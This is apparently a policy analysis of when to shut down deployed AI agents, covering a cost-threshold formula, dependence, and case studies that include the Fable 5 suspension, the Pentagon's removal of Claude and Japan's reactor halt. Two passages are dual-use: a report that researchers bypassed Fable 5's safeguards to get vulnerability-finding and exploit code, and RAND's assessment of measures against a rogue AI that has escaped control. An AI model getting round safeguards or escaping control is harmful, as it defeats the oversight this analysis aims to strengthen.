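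All of the inputs are hard to estimate, and r may be the hardest, because people so seldom stop a harmful system. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept for analysis. C is often uncertain too, and the threshold is proportional to it. If C in the example could be between $200 million and $3 billion, the threshold could be between 2.5% and 37.5%. A decision-maker who thinks the danger is 60% likely, or 1%, can still use that range, because a better estimate of C wouldn't change either decision. Expected cost may also be the wrong standard for an irrecoverable catastrophe, and a cautious decision-maker could reasonably order a shutdown at a probability well below p*.

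The comparison so far has been between a full shutdown and doing nothing, but an effective partial measure raises the probability of harm needed to justify a full shutdown. Suppose that cutting the agents' access to one outside service costs $100 million and prevents 30% of the harm, which makes it worth doing above a probability of 3.3%. Extending this to a full shutdown costs another $1.9 billion and prevents another $5 billion of harm, so the extension is worth doing only above 38%. If the only alternative were doing nothing, the full shutdown would be worth doing above 25%.

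### Whether dependence always raises the threshold

As people depend more on agents, the certainty of danger needed to justify stopping them can fall, even though a shutdown costs more. The threshold depends on the ratio of the shutdown's cost, C, to the possible harm, H, and the access that makes agents useful also lets them do more damage. If dependence triples C and multiplies H by ten, the threshold falls by 70%.

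Suppose a company's agents prepare supplier payments for clerks to approve. A shutdown would cost $1 million (C), the worst plausible failure would cost $20 million (H), and r is 0.8, so the threshold is 6.25%. The company then lets the agents send the money themselves. C rises to $3 million, but H rises to $200 million, so the threshold drops to 1.9%. The company now depends more on the agents, but it should also be quicker to shut them down. A year later it dismisses the clerks. The agents have no more access than before, so H stays the same, but C rises to $16 million because nobody can take over, and this raises the threshold to 10%.

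The premise therefore holds when dependence grows through the loss of alternatives, and may fail when it grows through wider access. It also holds for agents that are valuable but can do little harm. A hospital might rely on an agent that reads patients' monitors and alerts a nurse. If the agent can't change a dose or a record, stopping it could easily do more harm than its errors. Dependence can also lower r, because stopping a model leaves more scheduled tasks and running copies behind when its agents are spread across thousands of systems. A lower r raises the threshold without making the agents safer.

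### Waiting for evidence

A decision-maker who is unsure can investigate before acting. If p is below the threshold, the agents would keep running anyway, so an investigation takes only the investigators' time. If p is above it, waiting risks more harm but may prevent a needless shutdown.

Suppose that an investigation of d hours would settle whether the danger is real, and that if it is, each hour of delay adds g dollars of harm that a later shutdown can't undo. Waiting saves C if the alarm is false, which has probability 1 − p. It costs gd if the alarm is true. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

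p × g × d < (1 − p) × C

In the $10 billion example, suppose p is 40% and g is $300 million an hour. If C is $2 billion, investigating for up to ten hours before stopping is worthwhile. The limit falls to two hours if C is $400 million, and to 24 minutes if C is $80 million. Preparation therefore lowers the threshold and also makes it reasonable to stop first and investigate afterwards.

This calculation assumes that the harm grows steadily and that the shutdown will work as well later as it does now. If the agents are copying themselves or gaining access to new systems, neither assumption holds, and the limit is shorter.

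Evidence is also worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a danger is 5% likely, and a test flags 90% of real dangers and 10% of false ones. A positive result raises the probability to 32%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.6%. If the threshold for a shutdown is 25%, the result determines whether to shut the agents down. At a threshold of 40%, the agents would keep running whatever the result, so the decision-maker would need a better test. Sometimes the agents can be paused briefly to limit new harm during the investigation, instead of being left running. For example, the payments firm could pause its agents for 90 minutes and stay within its two-hour limit for fraud screening.

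### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 withdrawal shows how two sides can look at the same facts and disagree about different parts of the formula. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and another version of the same underlying model with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt that made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

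The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order cited national security without giving details, and its ban on foreign nationals covered even those employed by Anthropic. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts this as a 19-day suspension. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

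David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science advisers, defended the order by pointing to H, the size of the harm. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes him as arguing that if Fable's guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's cyber abilities will get them. Anthropic's reply was about r. It said that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, an attacker could have used another model, and the shutdown prevented almost nothing.

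With an invented C of $20 million and H of $10 billion, the threshold is 0.25% if r is 0.8 and 20% if r is 0.01. Anthropic did its own testing and had a lot at stake. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month. Its tests also covered only the reported technique, so they couldn't rule out that somebody would find a broader one, though Anthropic said no tester had yet done so.

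Customers lost access to the newest model and some working time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to find every internal tool, sales platform and workflow that called either model, then disable it or switch it to another model. Some programs might have adopted Fable 5 without anyone choosing it, because they automatically used the latest model. Before switching models, a company also had to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any regulations for its industry. Stopping and restarting takes this work even if the replacement works perfectly.

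The disruption continued after July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had got worse. A deployer that had tested its agents on the June 9 version would have had to test them again.

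Even so, the episode is weak evidence of what happens when people depend deeply on a model. Fable 5 was only three days old, and Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Most customers therefore lost only the difference between the newest model and the one they had been using the week before, so u in the formula was close to zero. The British MP Alistair Carns complained that UK hospitals had lost access, but Willing quotes him as saying they were only piloting the model. Neither Willing nor Greenberg Traurig names a service that failed because the model was unavailable. The cyber-defenders probably lost more, since Mythos 5 was harder to replace, though some had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April.

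### Deaths after Japan halted its reactors

Japan's nuclear shutdown is the best-studied case of shutting down something people depended on. Reactors supplied about 30% of the country's electricity before the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, and all of them were offline by May 2012. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2020) examines whether the halt itself caused deaths.

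Neidell and colleagues first looked at how prices rose when electricity companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Prices rose by about 10% in regions that had used almost no nuclear power and by up to 40% in regions that had relied on it. Because the government regulated household prices, these regional differences came from the supply of power, not from demand. The researchers then found that people used less electricity a month or two after a price rise, especially in winter. Finally, they compared deaths at different temperatures and prices, and found that very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

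They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country was similar, the national figure would be about 4,600. For the accident itself, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation in the long run, though no deaths so far are directly attributable to radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably did more harm than good.

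He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, agree that people died because they used less electricity but dispute why they used less. They estimate that higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in consumption. Most of it came from government campaigns that asked people to save power in summer, with targets of up to 15%. Officials advised households to use fans, or to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. He and Tanaka compared regions with different savings targets and found more deaths on hot days where the targets were higher. They put the total at nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year nationwide.

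That is almost seven times the yearly rate that the price study implies for the whole country. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the price study isolates the effect of prices and finds deaths in winter, while the other measures the effect of the energy-saving campaigns and finds deaths mainly in summer. Heating subsidies might have prevented deaths caused by higher prices, whereas the government could have prevented deaths caused by the campaigns by telling elderly people to leave the air conditioning on.

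Both studies also leave out the harm that a stopped system's replacement can do. The fossil fuels that replaced the reactors pollute the air, and *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019) examined how many deaths Japan and Germany could have avoided by cutting coal and gas instead of nuclear power. An overworked clerk or an outdated model that replaces an AI agent might also do harm.

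To conclude that the halt did more harm than good, we would need to compare the deaths it caused with the deaths another accident would have caused, multiplied by the probability of that accident. Neidell and colleagues instead compare deaths from the halt with deaths from the accident that had already happened. If the halt caused 4,600 deaths over four years and a second accident would have resembled the first, even certainty of that accident wouldn't have justified the halt on deaths alone. If the chance of an accident was 10%, it would have had to kill 46,000 people for the halt to break even. Someone who feared the loss of a reactor near a large city might have believed it would kill that many. The count also leaves out the ruined land and displaced families from an accident, and the economic cost of more expensive electricity from the halt. The evacuation deaths complicate the comparison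 further, since a precaution caused those too.

The people who died were in cold or overheated homes, often far from any reactor, and their electricity had never gone off. A dependency map would have missed these deaths because it would have shown the power supply still working. Anyone estimating the cost of a long shutdown of AI agents should therefore also ask what would become scarce or expensive, and who would go without.

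### Extreme measures against a rogue AI

The largest collateral costs come from measures against an AI that has escaped human control and spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, examines three such measures that the United States might try on its own at short notice.

Detonating nuclear weapons in space would send out electromagnetic pulses that could damage power grids, telecommunications and computers. Vermeer finds the effect on the AI highly uncertain because buildings shield the equipment inside them, but the damage to society could be massive. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the global internet would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and the control systems of critical infrastructure. The shutdown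 would probably be incomplete, and even if it worked it would only contain the AI, so people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. This would do less damage to infrastructure, but such programs are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

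Vermeer gives no dollar figures, but his argument is consistent with the threshold formula. Suppose a measure would cost $20 trillion and the harm would be $100 trillion. If the measure prevented half of the harm, it would be worth using above a probability of 40%. If it prevented only a tenth, the formula would give 200%, so no level of certainty could justify it. A high cost (C) is tolerable only if the measure prevents a large share of the harm (r), and Vermeer doubts that these measures would work reliably.

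The two also affect each other. Vermeer points out that a pulse attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back, since they too would need computers, communications and power. A smaller shutdown can have the same problem. If a company stops every agent during an attack, including those tracing the intruder, C is higher because of the lost defence and r is lower because the attack lasts longer.

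Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, and that governments should coordinate before a crisis so that they have options other than drastic action by one country. He expects narrower measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres, to do less collateral damage than a pulse attack when governments can identify specific targets.

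## Why dependence makes people reluctant to intervene

People who depend on AI agents may hesitate to stop them even when the danger exceeds the calculated threshold at which a shutdown is justified. They may hesitate longer as their dependence grows.

### The argument step by step

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Organisations give agents more and more of their work.
2. The other ways of doing that work wither.
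3. The cost of a shutdown becomes large, certain and visible, while the harm it would prevent stays uncertain.
4. Those who could order a shutdown therefore ask for more evidence and act later.

The second step can happen without anyone deciding on it. Suppose a town's benefits office lets agents assess claims. The clerks who used to do this retire or change jobs, those who remain get out of practice, and the office stops paying for the old software. The office could prevent this by paying for a fallback, so whether it happens depends on budgets.

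The third step combines size and certainty, but only size is a good reason for caution. After a shutdown, people can count the claims that went unpaid but not the harm that was prevented, and if the alarm was false, there was none to prevent. The threshold already accounts for this uncertainty because it multiplies the harm by its probability. An official who calculates an expected harm of $400 million and then discounts it because the harm might never happen is counting the uncertainty twice.

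The fourth step can follow even if everyone reasons well. Suppose that over a year, a provider learns that its agents may have a dangerous fault, while its customers come to rely on them more. A shutdown would prevent $8 billion of harm if the danger is real.

| Month | Probability that the danger is real | Cost of a shutdown | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | $200 million | 2.5% |
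| June | 6% | $640 million | 8% |
| December | 12% | $1.2 billion | 15% |

The danger becomes six times as likely, but the provider never has enough evidence to justify a shutdown, so each decision not to shut down is defensible on its own. If customers had kept their fallbacks and the cost of a shutdown had stayed at $200 million, the evidence available in June would have been more than enough to justify one.

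### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his shorter version of the first point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

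Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. Genus and Stirling explain that he blamed high control costs partly on entrenchment, meaning that other things have developed around the technology. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. Similarly, a firm that dismisses clerks because it expects agents to do all the work could then find that it needs agents for everything.

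Collingridge also proposed ways to lessen the dilemma. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find and fix quickly. If the control cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a wrong decision then wastes less money. He also argued that many small units allow more flexibility than a few very large ones, though they lose some economies of scale. For AI agents, this would favour spreading work over several providers that don't share infrastructure, even if each task then costs more.

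Collingridge's dilemma fits AI agents imperfectly. A deployer can sometimes replace a model in an afternoon, which a country can't do with its roads, but the work built around the model is hard to replace. Collingridge was also concerned with changing a technology's course, while a shutdown may last only a day. Critics have objected that the division into an early and a late stage is too simple, because people can influence a technology in between. That is encouraging for deployers, most of whom are probably still between the two stages.

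### Justified caution and distorted judgement

If shutting down agents would do more damage than before, a higher threshold for doing so is justified. An intensive-care unit should need better evidence than an advertising agency before it stops its agents. But judgement becomes distorted when the people deciding bear a different share of the harm from everyone else.

Suppose the decision-maker bears a share a of the collateral cost, C, and a share b of the harm, H, and considers only those. With p and r as before, stopping looks worthwhile when b × p × r × H > a × C, so the decision-maker's private threshold is

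p = (a / b) × C / (rH)

A decision-maker's threshold for a shutdown is the proper threshold multiplied by a/b, where a is their share of the losses from the shutdown and b is their share of the harm it would prevent. A company whose agents schedule deliveries of toxic chemicals might bear 80% of the losses from a shutdown but only 20% of the harm from a spill, because most of the harm would fall on people living near the route. If the proper threshold is 5%, the company will wait until it is 20% sure before shutting the agents down. Conversely, a regulator who would take the blame for a spill but loses nothing when deliveries stop may order a shutdown too readily.

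#### Blame for false alarms

When the threshold is low, many justified shutdowns turn out to be false alarms, and an official who expects criticism for each of them will want more certainty. If the official dreads a false alarm as much as a loss of B dollars, the threshold becomes

p = (C + B) / (rH + B)

If C is $400 million and rH is $8 billion, the proper threshold is a probability of 5%. If B is $1 billion, the official waits until the probability is almost 16%. Critics make this worse when they judge a shutdown by what turned out to be true rather than by what the official knew at the time. One remedy is to agree on automatic triggers in advance, so that nobody has to make an unpopular decision alone.

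#### Losses that fall on people with influence

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, describes how groups that form around a technology and want it to continue obstruct late attempts to control it. In a hypothetical case, shutting down AI agents would cost 20 banks $10 million each, or $200 million in total. There is an 80% chance that leaving the agents running would cost a million customers $300 each, or $300 million in total. The expected loss to customers is therefore $240 million, which is more than the shutdown would cost the banks, so the agents should be stopped. But all 20 banks will object to the finance ministry the same day, while the customers don't know that they are at risk.

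#### Rivals that keep running

A provider that withdraws its model may lose customers to a competitor. This hurts the provider much more than society, since the competitor now does the work. Customers can also switch quickly. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that within hours of the Pentagon formally blacklisting Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the US military's classified networks.

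The hesitation is partly justified if the competitor's agents have the same fault, because customers who switch would still be using faulty agents and the shutdown would prevent less harm. The providers would then have to shut down their agents together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed coordinated checkpoints for AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. But Perez points out that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle how to stop systems that are already running.

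#### Deployers that expect never to be cut off

Banks that are "too big to fail" can take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the cost. Deployers may have a similar reason to skip fallbacks, which look like a waste of money if they expect no government to dare shut down the agents.

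Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model. A fallback costs each firm $50,000 a year and would cut its loss in a shutdown from $1 million to $200,000. Because the fallback saves $800,000 in a shutdown, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of a shutdown is above 6.25%. Suppose also that the government receives a warning once every ten years on average. Each warning has an 8% chance of being true, and if it is true, a shutdown would prevent $8 billion of harm.

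| | All firms have fallbacks | No firm has one |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral cost | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Stopping threshold | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Response to an 8% warning | Shutdown | No shutdown |
| Yearly chance of a shutdown | 10% | About zero |
| Is a fallback worth buying? | Yes | No |

Both situations sustain themselves. When every firm has a fallback, the government can stop the agents without doing too much damage, so each firm is wise to keep its fallback. Without any fallbacks, the damage would be too great for the government to act, and each firm is right to save the money. A single firm that buys a fallback lowers the threshold by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Moving from the second situation to the first therefore takes a rule requiring fallbacks, or a government that has shown it will stop the agents despite the damage.

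### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to give up Claude, an AI model that many of its staff preferred. In late 2024 Claude's developer, Anthropic, had become the first AI company to meet the requirements for the Pentagon's classified networks, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them.

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude helped start its dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in a raid on Venezuela, and Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor that built Claude into its software, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a sign that the military could lose the software in the middle of a fight. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael raised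 this worry with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find they had no alternative. Recognising their dependence made them want to reduce it, which is the opposite of what the reluctance argument predicts.

The two sides then disagreed over the contract. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Ma's *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that three days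 later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The deadline was therefore September 2.

Allowing more time where stopping would do more harm is sensible, but the extra time also meant that the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after its own leaders had declared the model a security risk. If the risk was as serious as they said, the military's dependence on Claude prolonged it by months.

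#### Resistance and slow replacement

Many users didn't want to comply with the order to replace Claude. Air Force Times reported in March that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some people went back to doing such work by hand in Excel, which was slow but still possible. One official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. In this case, fear of blame made people more willing to stop using Claude, because the order had come from the top.

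The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay complying with the order, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. They didn't settle, but *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that on August 27 a federal judge struck down the wider blacklist and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. If the officer's agency was outside the Pentagon, the delay may have helped it. People who have seen a delay rewarded will be more tempted to delay the next time, even when the order responds to an urgent danger.

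Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude differed widely. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple, and that the slow part was retraining people and rebuilding what they had attached to Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Saunders's account is compatible with the Palantir source's, because an engineer can install a model long before anyone has permission to use it or knows how to use it well.

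#### What had happened by late 2026

Some parts of the military moved at once. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that on March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10, eight days after the deadline. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish that month and called relying on a single model a mistake.

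A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 11, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

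The removal took about seven months, roughly half of what Saunders had suggested, though the Pentagon may have shortened its certification process. Users can overestimate the disruption of losing a tool they like, and anyone who orders a shutdown should allow for that. The claim that operations didn't suffer is less certain, because Sankar's company sells the ability to switch models and Michael had led the fight with Anthropic. The hours that staff lost to Excel also might not count as an operational impact.

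The case shows that leaders can remove a tool against its users' wishes, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in an emergency. The Pentagon had months to act, competitors were eager to take over, and Kahn described the military's use of Claude as closer to using a chatbot than an independent agent. The case doesn't show that leaders could have removed Claude in an afternoon, or that they would have tried if every provider's models had the same fault.

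### The closure of Europe's airspace in 2010

A shutdown can also become harder to sustain after it has begun. In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull sent ash over Europe. Ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, as happened to all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet near Java in 1982 and a KLM jumbo jet over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. International guidance therefore told pilots to avoid ash altogether, and from April 15 authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for several days.

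Avoiding all ash had cost little when pilots could fly around it, but now the cloud covered some of the busiest airspace in the world, and the losses to airlines and stranded passengers grew every day. Over the weekend several airlines ran test flights, one with British Airways' chief executive on board, and reported no damage. On April 20 the UK's aviation regulator replaced the total ban with a limit on ash concentration that the manufacturers had accepted. In May it allowed flights in denser ash under certain conditions.

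Both pressure and better evidence may explain this change. The test flights were poor evidence, because the airlines that ran them were losing money and an engine could have escaped damage only because the aircraft missed the thickest ash. The manufacturers' agreement is stronger evidence, because an engine failure would have damaged their reputations. The regulator also kept a limit, which it might have dropped if it had simply given in to the airlines. But manufacturers could have worked out at any time since the 1980s how much ash an engine tolerates, and nobody needed the answer badly enough until the closure became expensive.

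Most likely, the losses determined when people looked for evidence, and that evidence then helped determine the new limit. Dependence may even have improved the rule, which had been stricter than necessary. But regulators and manufacturers had to settle a safety question within days while the airlines pressed them to reopen the airspace. Past losses add to this kind of pressure even though they are no reason to reopen, since reopening can only avoid the cost of further closure. Providers of AI agents can avoid having to decide under the same pressure by finding out in advance which faults are tolerable.

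### How often people stop harmful AI systems

If dependence makes people reluctant, they should be slowest to stop the systems they rely on most. The best available data come from Perez, who found no stop in about 80% of the AI incidents he studied. He also sorted all 1,213 incidents by how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic tools | 883 | 18% |
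| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Agentic systems | 120 | 32% |

Agentic systems were the most likely to be stopped, even when Perez compared incidents with the same type of harm. If people are expected to let agents run because they are useful, this result needs an explanation.

Reluctance also can't account for the whole 80%. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, nobody had both the technical means and the legal authority to stop the system. In the other 340, a stop was available and nobody used it. Reluctance to use an available stop can therefore explain at most 28% of all the incidents, and some of those must have had other causes, such as ignorance of the harm. Even this figure is uncertain, because the two language models that coded the incidents agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible. Perez also didn't count a withdrawal as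 a stop if it came after the harm was complete, so a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child appears as a case without a stop.

The higher rate of stopping among agentic systems is limited evidence about dependence, because Perez didn't record how many people relied on each system or whether they had an alternative. His definition of an agentic system includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical safety. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but nobody needed those cars to get to work. If most of the agentic systems were new and little used, their higher rate of stopping could even support the argument that dependence makes people reluctant to intervene. The sample is also small, so chance alone could have moved the 32% by about eight percentage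 points in either direction. Perez warns that his classification of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the coding.

Evidence from individual cases is mixed. US courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for years after researchers documented its errors and racial skew. Perez attributes this to the fact that no institution was set up to review or withdraw the program once it had become part of the court process. The Boeing 737 MAX was far more important to its users, yet the US aviation regulator grounded every aircraft of that type in 2019 on preliminary evidence. The regulator had clear authority to act, there had already been two fatal crashes, and airlines could partly make do with other aircraft.

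People also fail to stop things when stopping them would cause almost no disruption. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Dependence on the escalator can't explain why they didn't stop it, so an investigator who finds that nobody stopped a harmful agent should also ask whether anyone knew how to or thought it was their job.

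A better test would record when the first credible warning arrived, when somebody stopped the system, how many people relied on it and what alternatives they had. If dependence causes reluctance, the delay between warning and shutdown should be longer for systems without a fallback, even when the danger and the legal authority to intervene are similar. Until somebody collects such data, the argument rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on a few well-documented cases.

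### Signs that an organisation has become unwilling to stop

An organisation can look for signs of reluctance in its own records. A single sign may have an innocent explanation, but several together suggest that the organisation would hesitate in an emergency.

- Nobody can say what evidence would justify a shutdown, or the answer gets stricter each time a warning arrives.
- Managers keep postponing test shutdowns, or test only the agents that matter least.
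- The file on a possible shutdown contains a detailed estimate of lost revenue and no estimate of the harm from leaving the agents on.
- Reports that the agents are safe come mostly from people who would lose money or convenience if they stopped, and nobody else checks them.
- Somebody has cut the budget for a fallback on the grounds that the agents will never be switched off.
- Staff who receive an order to stop using a system ask for exemptions, or delay in the hope that someone will reverse it.
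- Managers have criticised people for raising false alarms but never for waiting too long.
- Warnings have become more serious over the past year, and so has dependence, but nobody has spent anything on making a shutdown cheaper.

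## Keeping a minimum service running without the agents

An organisation that can manage without its agents for a while has less reason to hesitate before stopping them. Graceful degradation means designing an operation to lose functions step by step when a part fails, instead of all at once. A phone with a low battery does this when it dims its screen and stops background updates so its owner can still make a call.

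The steps for a deployer are an ordered list of fallbacks, which are other systems, older versions or people that take over when the agents stop. The times below for starting each fallback are rough and assume some preparation.

| Fallback | What it preserves | How fast it starts | What also disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier model from the same provider | Nearly all the work, perhaps at lower quality | Minutes | A shutdown of the provider, or an order covering several of its models |
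| Another provider's model | Most of the work | Minutes if tested, weeks if not | A shutdown of all providers, a shared data centre, or too many customers switching at once |
| Fixed-rule software | Routine cases | Seconds if it is already running | Loss of the cloud or database it uses |
| A queue | The requests, but not the results | At once | Loss of its storage |
| Manual work | Urgent and difficult cases, in small numbers | Hours | Loss of the records or the sign-in service |

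The table lists the fallbacks in order of how much service they usually preserve, from most to least, but the reason for the shutdown may rule some of them out. If a model has a dangerous flaw, its predecessor may have it too. If the fault is in the deployer's own program, switching models won't help. If every provider stops, only rules, queues and people are left, so every essential function needs at least one fallback that uses no AI.

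Different functions can also use different fallbacks. The hypothetical payments firm could queue customer messages for up to three days. Simple software could match ledger entries with identical amounts and dates, and a clerk could check the rest.

*First Take*, a note from the consultancy Gartner, discusses a US bill that would let the government shut down AI models. It warns that agents tied directly to one vendor stop working as soon as that vendor's service does, and recommends software that can redirect their requests to another vendor or to an open model on the company's own servers. The open model would keep running if the vendor's service stopped, but the company would need to have the hardware already, and a government order might cover that model too.

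### Switching to another model

Redirecting requests to another model is quicker than choosing that model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced the ageing model behind a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint first ruled out many models because of bias, licensing, cost or rules about where data may be stored. Of the 11 that remained, two couldn't reliably produce output in the format that Verint's software reads, and a third could only after engineers added examples to its instructions. Another scored about nine percentage points lower than the old model on Verint's own test questions. None of the finalists could both process files and run in every region, so Verint chose two models. But the old instructions worked well with the new models, and rewriting them for a new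 model brought no clear improvement.

Verint knew that its model was going to be retired. A deployer hit by a sudden shutdown has no time to choose and test a replacement afterwards, so it has to do both while the agents are still running.

The new model also has to know what the old one was doing. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which software moved a conversation from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, and the user's last question always concerned a fact from the start of the conversation. The new model answered correctly 744 times when the software passed on the whole conversation, and never when it passed on only the last question. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells this kind of routing, and the models they used are old, but no model can recall a conversation it hasn't received. A chatbot that loses its history makes customers repeat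 themselves, whereas an agent may carry on with a plausible guess, and nobody may notice until several steps later.

Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) raises the possibility that a new model will read its predecessor's notes differently. A deployer should therefore test the replacement model with the real notes, not an empty store.

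### When everyone switches at once

Suppose provider A carries 40% of all agent traffic, and its rivals carry the other 60% and could handle 20% more than they do now. If provider A stops, the rivals can absorb an additional 12% of all traffic (0.2 × 60%), which is 30% of the displaced work. The remaining 28% of all traffic has to go to fallbacks that don't use these providers.

In general, if the stopped provider has a share m of the traffic and its rivals can increase their own traffic by a fraction s, the share of the displaced work that they can absorb is

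s × (1 − m) / m

or all of it, if the result is above 1. With s at 20%, the size of the stopped provider makes a large difference:

| Share of traffic that stops | Share of the displaced work that rivals can absorb |
|---|---|
| 10% | All |
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 13% |

To replace a provider with 40% of the traffic, its rivals would need enough spare capacity to handle 67% more traffic than they already carry, and they are unlikely to leave that much expensive hardware idle.

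A deployer won't discover this problem by testing its fallback when nobody else is switching. If the payments firm moves to a rival on an ordinary day, the test will succeed. The firm could pay for reserved capacity, but the rivals together can promise only 12 points without overselling. If 10 of the 40 displaced points are essential work, the rivals can handle all of it, provided they serve it first. If they accept requests at random, about seven of those 10 points will go unserved.

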